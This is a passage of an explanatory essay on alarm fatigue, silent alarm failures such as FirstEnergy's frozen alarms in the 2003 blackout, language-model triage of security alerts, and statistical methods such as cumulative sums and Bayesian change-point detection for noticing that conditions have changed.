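The best measurements of alarm volume come from intensive care. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors of 461 adults at the University of California, San Francisco, during March 2013, a total of 2,558,760. Most were silent text messages, but the audible ones came to 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

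Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms by comparing them with other signals from the patients, and judged 88.8% false. For example, if an alarm indicated that the heart had stopped but the pressure in the patient's artery hadn't dropped, they counted it as false. Many true alarms didn't need a response either. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially deadly rhythm, 93% came from episodes too short to treat.

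Drew and colleagues also describe a patient's death that made the news in 2010. The monitor had sounded several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, and nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

### Whether false alarms make people stop responding

Psychologists call it the cry wolf effect when false alarms make people respond more slowly or less often. The evidence for it is not entirely consistent.

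*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) reports 396,011 alarms over two months in three Swedish emergency departments. Staff confirmed the most severe alarms after a median of 11 seconds, and that time grew by one second for every 128 extra alarms an hour. For less severe alarms, the median was 132 seconds and grew by one second for about every five extra alarms an hour. Technical alarms alone rose from about 100 an hour at five in the morning to 350 in the afternoon. If these relations hold over that range, the extra 250 alarms an hour add about two seconds to the response time for the most severe alarms and about 50 seconds for less severe ones.

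Staff therefore seem to prioritize the most serious alarms. One nurse compared the alarms to the boy who cried wolf, but Johansson and colleagues couldn't measure how many were false. Busy hours also bring more patients, so the delays may come from workload rather than distrust.

Experiments can separate distrust from other reasons for ignoring alarms, and some do find distrust. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots did a task like flying while a display warned them of nearby aircraft. The pilots complied with the warnings less as false alarms became more common, but their flying improved, so ignoring the warnings had a benefit as well as a cost.

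Air traffic controllers at work did not show the effect. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined 497 alerts warning that two aircraft were getting too close, and 47% were false. Facilities with more false alerts had no more missed or delayed responses to true ones. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of such alerts were nuisances, as were 91% of warnings that an aircraft was too low.

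The difference is probably because controllers have their own view of the traffic. Wickens and colleagues found that controllers often acted before the alert sounded, so they didn't need to trust it. A nurse in another room has only the alarm. Having a separate source of information would also explain an odd result that *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites from research on collision warnings. In one study, when the system missed a critical event, drivers whose system had been unreliable coped better than drivers whose system had always been right, because the first group had been ignoring the warnings and watching the road.

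### AI systems that triage alerts

Companies employ security analysts to review alerts about possible attacks on their computers, often tens of thousands a day. *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes a team of AI agents for this work, cites estimates that range from 40–45% to nearly 99% for the share of alerts that are false. Language models can now handle triage, the initial decision to close an alert or pass it on. Closing false alerts relieves analysts' fatigue, but if a model closes an alert about a real attack, that alert may never get a second look.

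AI models scored well in early tests on small, prepared sets of alerts, but when most alerts are false, accuracy mostly measures how well a system handles the false ones. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 classified 98 of 100 alerts correctly, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified 96. On another set of 35 alerts, they scored 97% and 89%, but only five of those alerts were real attacks, and each model missed one.

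Larger tests found many more wrong dismissals. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated the logs of a company like Google, with attacks hidden in them. Language models removed 90% of the false alerts, but they also removed 31–44% of the attacks. Suppose 1,000 alerts include ten attacks, each with one alert. After this triage, about 105 alerts remain, of which about six are attacks. The analysts find that their alerts are about six times as likely to be real, but the remaining alerts don't show them that about four attacks were removed.

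Canale got better results by limiting which alerts the model could close. A fixed rule sent every alert with a risk score of 0.9 or more to the analysts, and the model could close the others only if its confidence was at least 0.9. With Google's Gemini 4 as the model, the system kept 61% of attacks, with 5.8 false alerts a day. The fixed rule sent about 80% of the detected attacks to the analysts, and the model wrongly closed none of the 25 left to it. Zero errors in 25 cases is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 11%, and the model wrongly closed four attacks in three new simulations.

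The system did much worse on new kinds of attack, detecting only 17% of attacks of types that Canale had held back while tuning it. Further training can make this worse. After Canale trained a small triage model with reinforcement learning, the model closed 43–86% of alerts from unfamiliar attack types, up from 36% before training, with an increase in all six runs. Training had apparently made the model more likely to dismiss what it didn't recognize, which would be a problem in an emergency.

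Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, studied how such mistakes happen. They replayed four days of recorded company logs and gave AI agents 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from attacks. The agents had to search the logs for evidence before deciding. They missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts, depending on which of five common ways of organizing their reasoning they used. Asking an agent to review its own answer made the results worse. One kind of self-review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong.

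The agents were especially poor at interpreting empty search results. When their searches returned no records, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. The agents treated the lack of records as evidence of safety, even though they may have searched the wrong machine or the wrong ten minutes.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, another challenges it and a third judges between them. The system requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. It missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts and passed 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, only slightly more than the 18.0% that were attacks.

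Two features of the test make this result look better than it is. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two detection rules that never fired on harmless activity in the sample. Anyone who knew this could have outperformed the system by escalating every alert from those two rules. Attacks also made up a far larger share of the alerts than they do at most companies. The system seems to have escalated about 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, or 1.2%. If only 1 alert in 1,000 came from an attack, about 92% of its escalations would be false alarms at the same error rate.

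### The silent control room of 14 August 2003

FirstEnergy, a power company in Ohio, ran its part of the grid from a control room where computers sounded an alarm whenever a line, switch or voltage needed attention. On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, the alarms stopped. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the alarm program apparently stalled while handling one event, and new readings piled up behind it. FirstEnergy had nothing in place to warn its operators if the alarm program failed.

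| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | The last valid alarm comes in |
| 14:32 | American Electric Power (AEP), a neighbouring company, calls about a shared line that briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy has no alarm for it |
| 14:41 | The main server fails and hands the stalled alarm program to a backup |
| 14:54 | The backup server fails |
| 15:05 | A high-voltage line touches a tree and disconnects |
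| 15:08 | Computer staff restart the main server. All the startup checks pass, but the alarm program stays frozen |
| 15:19 | AEP calls again. FirstEnergy's operator replies that there have been no alarms, so he sees no problem |
| 15:32 and 15:41 | Two more high-voltage lines touch trees and disconnect |
| 15:42 | An operator tells the computer staff, "Nothing seems to be updating on the computers" |
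| 16:05 | A fourth high-voltage line disconnects, and the failures begin to spread beyond Ohio |

The 2003 blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. *The 2003 Northeast Blackout* (Minkel) reports at least 11 deaths.

Although its alarms had failed, FirstEnergy's computer system generally went on collecting accurate data and sending it to neighbouring companies. The operators could have found the lost lines by going through their screens one at a time, but they had no reason to while they believed the alarms were working. The failing servers had automatically paged the computer staff, who didn't tell the control room.

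The operators dismissed the phone calls because their alarms were silent, when they could have used the calls to check whether the alarms were working. AEP's measurements came from its own end of the line and didn't depend on FirstEnergy's alarm program. Power plants also called to report voltage spikes. One operator concluded that the trouble must be "somebody else's problem".

It's harder to say how much the silent alarms contributed to the blackout. The Task Force calculated that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05 could have prevented the wider collapse. With working alarms, the operators would have learned of the first lost line an hour before that deadline. Instead, they realized the system was in trouble at about 15:45, some 40 minutes later. But they might not have used the extra time to cut demand. They had no formal training for such an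 emergency, and they didn't cut demand in the 20 minutes they had.

The Midwest ISO, which was responsible for reliability across the region, had too many warnings at once. Around 15:00 its software listed several hundred limits that would be broken if another piece of equipment failed. The ISO also received alarms about switches on FirstEnergy's lines, but its operators missed them. The alarms gave the name of the switch but not the line, so somebody had to look up which line it was on.

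Jones interviewed Todd Parcey, who was supervising Ontario's grid that afternoon, for *An insider's perspective on the worst blackout in North America*. At 4:11 p.m. Parcey saw four alarms, and then about 30,000 more. He recognized the first four or five before "everything just scrolled right off the page". No one could have read the rest, but he could tell from their number alone that the disturbance was huge. His team took about a minute to recover from the confusion and then began to work out which parts of the grid were still running. FirstEnergy's operators, who were much closer to the cause, had taken an hour and a half to notice that anything was wrong with their computers.

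### How much a silent hour reveals

Suppose a control room normally gets 20 alarms an hour, arriving independently of one another. The number in any hour then follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of getting none is

P(no alarms in an hour) = e^(−20) ≈ 0.000000002

The chance that a working alarm system stays silent for an hour is about 2 in a billion. Even if the system fails silently in only one hour out of 10,000, a silent hour is about 50,000 times as likely to come from a failure as from a quiet grid.

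The operators don't need to wait an hour. If a working system normally produces 20 alarms an hour, the chance that it stays silent for t minutes is e^(−t/3), which is 3.6% for 10 minutes and about 1 in 22,000 for 30. A program that raised a warning after every half hour of silence would give a false warning about once every six and a half weeks. If FirstEnergy normally received alarms at that rate, the program would have warned its operators at 14:44, 21 minutes before the first of the three lines failed.

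The calculation assumes that alarms are independent, but real alarms often come in bursts. Suppose the 20 alarms an hour come in bursts of ten, with an average of two bursts an hour. The chance of a silent hour is then e^(−2), or about 14%, so silence is weak evidence of a problem. The normal rate may also drop at night. Before choosing a limit, designers should therefore check past records for how often silent hours occurred at the same time of day.

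As evidence of a fault, a frozen alarm screen is closer to noise than to a reversed signal, since it looks the same whether or not the grid has one. Silence still comes to indicate danger, because the harm depends on whether somebody responds. Suppose a serious fault occurs in one hour out of 50, and operators fail to contain 1% of such faults when their alarms work and half when their alarms are dead. The chance of disaster is then 1 in 5,000 in an hour with the usual alarms, and 1 in 100 in a silent hour, when the alarms are almost certainly dead.

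### Silence from the places hit hardest

In a disaster, the danger can keep people from reporting it. Silence is then more common where the damage is worse, which makes the reversal stronger.

Tweets were a poor guide to where the damage was worst after Hurricane Sandy struck New York in October 2012. The researcher Kate Crawford pointed out in 2013 that more tweets about the storm came from Manhattan than from anywhere else. Very few came from Breezy Point, Coney Island and Rockaway, which had suffered more. Power cuts had drained people's phones and shut down parts of the mobile network.

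A simple model shows when this happens. The number of reports from a district is roughly

reports = residents × share with damage to report × share who can send a report

Take two districts with 10,000 residents each. In the first, 5% have damage and 90% of those can send a message, which gives 450 reports. In the second, 60% have damage but only 5% of those can send a message, which gives 300. Damage is 12 times as common in the second district, but the share of affected residents who can report it is 18 times smaller. An agent that sends rescue crews wherever the most reports come from will therefore send them to the less damaged district.

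Seismologists see a similar pattern in online questionnaires about earthquakes. After a destructive earthquake, the responses can form a ring on the map around an empty centre, where people have lost their connections or have more urgent things to do.

The quietest places aren't always the worst hit, though. Yury Kryvasheyeu and colleagues (2016) found that places with more tweets about Sandy per person had also suffered more economic damage per person. Part of the disagreement comes from how one counts. Manhattan has so many residents and Twitter users that it has the highest raw count even in good weather. Averages over many places and several days can also hide a few neighbourhoods that went quiet on the worst night. As with the counts of Facebook users during the Los Angeles fires, an agent should compare the number of messages from each district with that district's normal level. The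 number of phone masts still working there is a useful check, since it directly measures people's ability to report.

### Remedies and how they fail

#### Heartbeats

A heartbeat is a message that a device sends at fixed intervals. If the messages stop, the device or the connection has failed. When there are no alarms, the heartbeat shows whether the device has nothing to report or is unable to report.

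The receiver needs a limit on how many messages can go missing before it gives a warning. Suppose a sensor sends one every 30 seconds and the network loses 1% of them at random. Warning after every missing message would produce about 29 false alarms a day. Warning after three in a row would produce about one a year and still detect a real failure within about 90 seconds. But networks tend to lose messages in clusters during storms, so there would be more false alarms than this when people are busiest.

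A heartbeat can also continue after the function that matters has stopped. FirstEnergy's startup checks at 15:08 confirmed that the server and all the expected programs were running, and a heartbeat from the server would have confirmed the same. A useful heartbeat must come from the last step of alarm processing. For example, the alarm program could send one only after it has checked a new reading. The people who rely on the alarms should also see the warning when a heartbeat is missing, since FirstEnergy's automatic pages went only to the computer staff.

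#### Alerts on missing data

Missing data can look like ordinary data. Some of FirstEnergy's paper charts kept scrolling after the servers failed, with the pens fixed at the last valid measurement. The Task Force found no sign that any operator noticed the flat lines. A program that looked only for empty fields would have missed them. It would need to check the age of each measurement and flag values that normally vary but have stopped changing.

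Such alerts can easily become the largest source of alarm fatigue. About 85% of the alarms that Johansson and colleagues counted were technical ones, which sound when a monitor can't read the patient's vital signs, often because of a loose sensor. The San Francisco monitors handled one such problem in stages. A noisy heart signal at first produced only a silent message on the screen. The monitor sounded a warning only if the interference continued until it had to stop checking for dangerous rhythms, at which point silence no longer gave any information about the patient's heart rhythm.

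#### Test faults

Staff can also send a harmless, artificial fault through the system and check that the alarm appears. This tests everything from the sensor input to the operator's screen, including the part that froze at FirstEnergy. A test every 15 minutes would have exposed the failure by about 14:30.

At that rate, though, the tests add 96 alarms a day. A program should therefore receive the test alarms and alert people only when one fails to arrive. This keeps the operators from learning to dismiss alarms as tests, but it doesn't test the last step, from the screen to the person, so someone still has to check that by hand now and then. A test alarm may also arrive when alarms for real faults would not, if it takes a different path through the software or if the system handles only familiar faults.

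The method works for AI triage too. If a triage system wrongly closes 40% of attack alerts, a company that mixes five realistic test attacks a day into its queue has a 92% chance of catching at least one wrong dismissal on the first day.

#### Grouping and suppression

Grouping combines alarms that probably have the same cause. It would have helped the Midwest ISO, whose operators needed to see one lost line rather than several switch changes. In a flood like Ontario's, a useful display would hold the first few alarms in place and show a running count of the rest. But a group can hide a separate fault that happens at the same time. Operators could miss a fire alarm among thousands of power alarms during a blackout, so designers should group by equipment and cause as well as by time.

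Suppression removes alarms, and it is riskier because people decide during normal times which alarms to suppress. In Canale's simulation, the system ran through a period of ordinary activity, learned which detection rules fired on harmless events, and silenced them. This made the alerts far more useful against familiar attacks, but the system lost two thirds of its ability to find new types. A designer can limit the damage by making every suppression expire and by lifting suppression when several suppressed alarms fire together.

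It's safer to remove the cause of the false alarms. Earlier hospital studies that Johansson and colleagues cite reduced heart alarms by 9% to 50% by adjusting thresholds to the patient and preparing the skin properly before attaching electrodes. Drew and colleagues recommend that monitors use all available heart leads, since a signal too weak in one is often clear in another. Skin preparation and extra leads also improve the signal in an emergency. Adjusted thresholds need more care, because a limit that suits a stable patient may be too loose once the patient gets worse.

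### The sepsis alert that a hospital switched off

Sometimes an emergency changes an alarm's inputs so much that its owners stop using it. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Before the pandemic, the University of Michigan's hospital used a program from Epic Systems, a medical records company, to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis and alert staff when the risk was high.

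The hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020. In a 2021 letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Samuel Finlayson and colleagues explained that Covid-19 had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, and that the program was producing false alerts. Fever had become a weaker sign of sepsis, which the program was designed to detect, but it was still a sign of illness, so its meaning hadn't reversed.

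Other hospitals saw the same surge. Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) counted the program's alerts at 24 hospitals in the weeks before and after their first Covid-19 patients arrived. Daily alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%, so the share of patients who triggered one each day more than doubled, from 9% to 21%. The count doesn't show how many of the extra alerts were false. Some may have been correct, because hospitals had cancelled routine operations, which left them with sicker patients on average, and Covid-19 can itself cause sepsis.

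Michigan probably lost only a limited benefit by switching off the alerts. In a separate evaluation of the program on the hospital's patients from 2018 and 2019, Wong and colleagues had found that it missed two thirds of those with sepsis and that only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition. But staff could now mistake a missing alert for a low-risk result, much as pilots could take the silence of the stall warning on Air France 447 as a sign of safe flight. A hospital can avoid that confusion by displaying "sepsis alert off" where the alert would have appeared.

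## Detecting that conditions have changed

Staff at the Michigan hospital switched off the sepsis alerts because they could see that Covid-19 had changed what a fever meant. An agent working without such staff needs its own way to detect that the meaning of a familiar reading may have changed. Designers can build this check in five steps.

1. Choose what to watch. The proxy is one candidate, but early results of the agent's decisions and measurements from outside the agent often reveal more.
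2. Set a baseline, meaning the normal value and spread of each quantity for that hour and day.
3. Choose a detector, which turns a stream of readings into an alarm or a probability.
4. Set its threshold by weighing false alarms against detection delay, the time between the change and the alarm.
5. Decide what a detection permits the agent to do.

### Adding up small deviations

A detector that reacts only to a single extreme reading can miss a smaller change that lasts. The cumulative sum detector, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up deviations over time:

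S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k), with an alarm when S_t exceeds h

Here x_t is the newest reading's distance from the baseline, in standard deviations. It averages zero in normal conditions, so subtracting k pulls the sum down. The sum can't go below zero, because a large negative sum from a long normal period would delay the next alarm. Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control* that the best k is half the size of the shift designers want to catch, so k = 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation.

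Suppose a detector monitors a street for a drop in traffic, and x_t is the number of standard deviations by which traffic falls below the usual count. In these invented readings, the street begins to empty after the fourth reading, and h is 5.

| Reading | Shortfall x_t | S_(t−1) + x_t − 0.5 | S_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
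| 5 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 9 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 6.6 | 6.6, alarm |

The alarm came on the sixth reading after the change. No reading reached 2.5 standard deviations from normal, so the common rule of waiting for one at three standard deviations would have missed the change.

A detector that adds up only excess traffic would stay at zero while the street emptied. Designers who want to detect unusually low traffic need a sum that grows when readings fall.

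### Setting the threshold

For k = 0.5 and h = 5, the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives an average of 465 readings between false alarms and a delay of 10.4 readings in detecting a shift of one standard deviation. Both figures are for a pair of detectors, one for rises and one for falls. The formula above detects shifts in only one direction, so it produces half as many false alarms, about one per 930 readings. Its delay is still about ten readings.

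Bourazas also gives an approximation, due to David Siegmund, that works for other thresholds. With k = 0.5 and b = h + 1.166, it becomes

readings between false alarms ≈ 2(e^b − b − 1)

delay for a shift of one standard deviation ≈ 2(b − 1)

| Threshold h | Readings between false alarms | Delay in readings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 119 | 6 |
| 5 | 938 | 10 |
| 7 | 7,020 | 14 |
| 10 | 141,000 | 20 |

Raising h from 5 to 10 doubles the delay but makes false alarms 150 times rarer. A few extra readings therefore make detection much more reliable, if the agent has time to wait for them.

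The right threshold depends on how rare crises are. Suppose the detector takes a reading every minute and a crisis empties the street once in ten years, or 5.3 million minutes. With h = 5, there are about 5,600 false alarms for each real one. In the worked example at the start, the busy road became the safer choice once the probability of a crisis passed 1 in 1,800, so this alarm alone wouldn't justify changing roads. With h = 7, there are about 750 false alarms for each real one, so an alarm would justify changing roads, but detection takes four minutes longer.

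These figures assume that readings are independent, but traffic counts aren't, because one slow minute tends to follow another. Bourazas shows that a detector designed to raise a false alarm every 200 readings raises one every 38 if half of each deviation carries over into the next reading. The usual remedy is to predict each reading from the previous ones and give the detector the prediction errors.

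The simple three-standard-deviation rule detects large shifts slightly faster than the pair of cumulative sums. According to the textbook chapter, it takes 2.0 readings on average to detect a shift of three standard deviations, compared with 2.6 for the cumulative sums, but 44 to detect a shift of one standard deviation. An evacuation can empty a street suddenly or gradually, so designers may want to run both methods.

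### Estimating the probability of a change

A cumulative sum produces an alarm but no probability. Bayesian change-point detection produces probabilities for how long ago conditions last changed. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, call this time the run length. Their method keeps a probability for every possible run length and updates them all with each reading:

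P(run continues) ∝ P(run length so far) × fit × (1 − H)

P(new run starts) ∝ sum over all run lengths of P(run length so far) × fit × H

The fit is the probability of the new reading, given the earlier readings in that run. H, the hazard, is the chance of a change at each step. The method then rescales the probabilities so they add up to one.

As a simplified example of the hazard's effect, suppose that conditions either have or haven't changed, and that each new reading is 50 times as likely if they have. With a hazard of 1 in 250, the probability of a change is 17% after one such reading and 91% after two. With a hazard of 1 in 10,000, it is 0.5% after one, 20% after two and 93% after three. *Bayesian Online Change Point Detection for Baseline Shifts* (2022) describes the hazard as the setting that adjusts sensitivity, much like h. Strong evidence makes up for a poor guess at the hazard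 within a reading or two, but weak evidence takes much longer.

Adams and MacKay applied the method to daily returns of the Dow Jones stock index from July 1972 to June 1975. They assumed about one change in volatility per 250 trading days and plotted the run length beside events such as the 1973 oil embargo. They didn't count false alarms or measure delays, so the example doesn't show how reliable the method is.

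An agent can't use this probability directly to choose a road, because conditions can change without a crisis. For example, a street also empties on a public holiday.

#### Hidden-regime models

A hidden-regime model, usually called a hidden Markov model, distinguishes between kinds of change. Designers list a few regimes, such as normal, holiday and evacuation. For each, they estimate which readings it produces and how often it gives way to the others. After every reading, the agent updates the probability of each regime:

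P(regime now) ∝ P(reading | regime) × sum over earlier regimes of P(regime | earlier regime) × P(earlier regime)

A model with a list of regimes lets the agent recognize conditions it has met before and reuse what worked, whereas the basic change-point method starts learning from scratch after each change. But designers need data or sound assumptions about every regime, and the model will assign a new kind of emergency to the closest regime on its list, even if the fit is poor.

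An agent that tracks regimes may also be tracking the wrong thing. Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, points out that regime models in finance follow returns, volatility and correlations, so they can show that the market has changed but not whether a particular trading model still works. When Sanderink added regime estimates to a program that predicted a stock-ranking model's errors, the program's correlation score changed by less than 0.001.

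### When the baseline absorbs the crisis

Traffic grows and habits change, so designers have to update the baseline. If it updates too fast, though, the emergency soon looks normal.

Suppose the baseline moves 10% of the way towards each new reading. A lasting fall of one standard deviation then appears as a shortfall of 1, then 0.9, then 0.81 and so on. Ignoring noise, the cumulative sum rises to only 1.7 before falling back to zero. With a fixed baseline, the detector would raise an alarm after about ten readings.

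Slow declines are even easier to miss. If traffic falls by 0.02 standard deviations per reading, it never drops more than 0.2 standard deviations below this baseline, because the baseline falls too. After 500 readings, traffic is ten standard deviations below its starting level, but the detector has accumulated almost no shortfall. An exchange's trading pause has the same weakness if its reference price falls with the market.

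Designers can stop updating the baseline whenever S_t passes a set level, for example half of h. They can also keep a second baseline that changes over months, or compare each reading with the same hour in earlier weeks. But a frozen baseline makes any lasting change look like an emergency that doesn't end. The lockdowns of 2020 would have kept such an alarm on for months. Someone has to decide when to accept the new conditions as normal, which can't be determined from the readings alone.

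### Why inputs alone are not enough

All these detectors can work from the inputs the agent already uses. This is also their main limit, for the reason given below.

1. The detector calculates its output from the inputs alone.
2. If a change leaves the distribution of the inputs the same, the distribution of the detector's output also stays the same.
3. A reversal can leave the inputs looking ordinary. A street that is empty every night may be empty tonight because of a fire.
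4. The detector is then no more likely to raise an alarm after the reversal than before it.
5. Outcomes would reveal the reversal, but they usually arrive after the agent has had to act.
6. An agent with only its usual inputs and final outcomes will therefore learn of such a reversal too late.

A monitor that can't see outcomes can't detect a change in how inputs relate to outcomes if the inputs themselves stay the same. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes this as a limit that better engineering can't remove. When its tests changed only that relation, none of the monitoring measures changed. Sanderink proved a version of the result and demonstrated it on images. A detector that pooled error estimates from 10,000 images identified corrupted images with an AUC of 0.955. When Sanderink changed the correct labels but not the images,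 the AUC was exactly 0.5, the same as guessing.

The third step is easier to dispute because it requires all the inputs, and the relationships between them, to look ordinary. A fire at night may leave the traffic count on one street unchanged while it jams the road out of the district. Designers can often defeat the argument by adding inputs such as traffic on that road.

Automated agents can't always detect that conditions have changed, because people may deliberately make the inputs look normal. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) gives the example of fraudsters who make their transactions match the statistical profile of legitimate ones.

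A detector can also miss a change that is visible in its inputs if it first reduces them to a summary. Some monitors score how unusual each reading is, then test whether the scores keep their normal pattern. *Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) constructs a very large shift in two measurements that leaves this pattern exactly as it was. A later paper, *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026), replaces images of handwritten digits with letters chosen to have matching scores, and the monitor can't detect the switch. These results show that the absence of an alarm is evidence only about the quantity the monitor measures. The shifts were built to escape detection, so they don't show how often real ones would.

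How long the fifth step takes depends on the task. A trading program receives the price of its trade within seconds, while a bank may wait months to learn whether a borrower defaults.

### Ways around the limit

Early outcomes, corroborating signals, official declarations and probes bring in new information, so they can reveal a change in conditions even when the agent's existing inputs look ordinary. Disagreement between models can't do this, because the models use those same inputs.

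#### Early outcomes

An agent may be able to detect a change before the final outcome is known. Sanderink studied a model that ranked up to 100 US stocks by their expected returns, mainly over the next 20 trading days. One detector compared the rankings with the returns so far in each period and fed the results into a cumulative sum. It had an AUC of 0.796 and raised alarms a median of 25 trading days sooner than a measure based on completed periods. A rule based on the VIX, an index of expected volatility, did no better than chance.

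Acting on a good detector can still be a mistake. In Sanderink's historical simulation, a strategy that used the slower measure to decide when to stop trading stayed out of the market about 47% of the time. Its largest loss in a crisis fell only from 7.4% to 6.7%, while its Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, fell from 2.73 to 1.88. A false alarm may delay a driver by only a few minutes, but a trader misses the returns of every day spent out of the market.

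A navigation service could look for drivers who turn back. During the Skirball fire, officers at roadblocks turned away cars that navigation apps had sent there. U-turns on a recommended route would have shown the service within minutes that drivers weren't getting through, long before it received notice of the official closure. But somebody has to drive towards the danger first, and the signal fails if nobody there realizes they should turn around.

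#### Corroborating signals

Suppose the traffic alarm with h = 7 has put the probability of a crisis at 1 in 750, and a fire map shows a fire nearby in 90% of crises and 1% of other cases. If the map shows a fire, the odds of a crisis rise by a factor of 90 and the probability to about 11%. If the map shows no fire, the probability drops to about 1 in 7,400, and the agent can go back to preferring the empty road.

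Concluding from a map that there is no fire is risky, because a new fire may not appear on the map for an hour. An agent should give an old map much less weight when it shows no fire than when it shows one.

#### Disagreement between models

Models that agree on familiar data may disagree on unfamiliar data. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) describe a detector based on this in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*. They train a model whose last layer can generate many slightly different versions of its predictions. On ordinary data, they repeatedly record the highest rate at which any version contradicts the main model. Once deployed, the detector raises an alarm if the highest rate on new data exceeds nearly all the recorded rates.

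The aim is to catch harmful shifts without reacting to harmless ones, and Nguyen and colleagues report few false alarms in tests on images and hospital records. But their guarantees assume that the inputs shift. All the versions also learn from the same data, so if empty roads were safe in that data, the versions will probably all classify the evacuated road as safe. In a related result, Sanderink found that estimates of the stock-ranking model's error were informative for individual stocks, but pooling them to identify bad trading days gave an AUC of only about 0.55.

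#### Official declarations

An evacuation order can alert an agent to a danger that doesn't appear in its own readings. The absence of an order is much weaker evidence of safety. If officials issue an order within the first hour of only half of all fires, its absence during that hour at most halves the odds of a fire. Delays in passing on the order weaken the evidence further. An agent should therefore treat an order as enough to establish an emergency, but never require one before becoming cautious.

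#### Small safe probes

An agent can also test conditions with a small action. For example, a dispatcher can call a courier, and a trading program can sell one contract and watch the price. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) describes earlier research on active change detection, in which an agent chooses among measurements that each use resources and balances delay, exploration and false alarms.

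A probe has to be safe even if the agent's worst suspicion is true, so an agent can't send a driver to check whether a street is on fire. The probe must also be large enough to reveal the problem. The exchange reported that the bid-ask spread mostly stayed narrow during the 2010 flash crash, so selling a single contract would usually have looked normal, even though 75,000 contracts were far more than the market could absorb.

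### Learning when to use a proxy

Environment-adaptive covariate selection, the method that Zuo and Wang tested on bicycle rentals, learns when to keep or drop a proxy. It fits a separate model for each combination of measurements, using records from many environments. It then learns which model works best for readings with a given spread and correlation. In a new environment, it can choose a model before any outcomes are known.

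In the main simulation, the outcome is Y = C1 + C2 + noise. The agent can't observe C1, but it has a proxy, X = C1 − C2 + noise. C1, C2 and the two noise terms each start with a standard deviation of one. Zuo and Wang created new environments by shifting the average of C1 or by adding noise to C2 or X. They used 20 training environments for each type of shift, with 100 observations per environment, and repeated the simulation 1,000 times.

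The proxy, X, improved predictions until its own noise became too large. If X's coefficient is 0.5 and the average of C1 hasn't moved, the agent should drop X once X's variance exceeds C2's by more than 4. This difference is normally 2, and the agent can measure it without seeing any outcomes. The method kept the proxy only where it helped, and had a lower error than always keeping or always dropping it. When outcomes were very noisy and there were few environments or observations, the method could do worse than always keeping the proxy.

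Zuo and Wang also tested a more flexible method that adjusts every coefficient to the new environment. It was more accurate in familiar conditions, with a mean squared error of 1.81 in the reference simulation, compared with 2.11 for the method that chooses measurements. On the bicycle data, its error was 30.37, compared with 33.78. But when the training environments contained no disturbances, the flexible method was less accurate, with an error of 3.45 compared with 2.42.

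The flexible method could also fail badly on unfamiliar data. In one test on US incomes, its error was 24.11 in Alaska, whose data looked unlike that of any state in training, compared with 0.89 for choosing measurements and 0.78 for ordinary regression. Data from an emergency will probably also look unlike the training data, so choosing among a few fixed models is the safer approach.

Neither approach can distinguish two shifts that produce the same readings. Extra noise in C1 and extra noise in X are one such pair, as the first section explained. Raising the average of C1 and raising the average of X by the same amount are another, but only the change in C1 affects the outcome.

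The selection method also can learn to drop a proxy only if some training environment disrupted it, and records of emergencies are scarce. In these simulations the proxy became noisy but did not reverse. Dropping a reversed proxy would keep the agent from following it into danger, but the agent would still need other information to find a safe route.

### Early-warning signs

Some scientists look for general signs that a system is about to change suddenly, whatever the cause. The best known is slowing recovery from small disturbances. Suppose a system keeps a fraction φ of each deviation from one step to the next:

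deviation at next step = φ × current deviation + noise

Let φ be the fraction of a disturbance that remains after one step. If φ is 0.5, a disturbance shrinks by half in one step. If φ rises to 0.9, shrinking by half takes about seven steps, and the variance of the readings becomes about four times as large. A monitor can therefore look for readings that increasingly resemble the previous ones and vary more widely.

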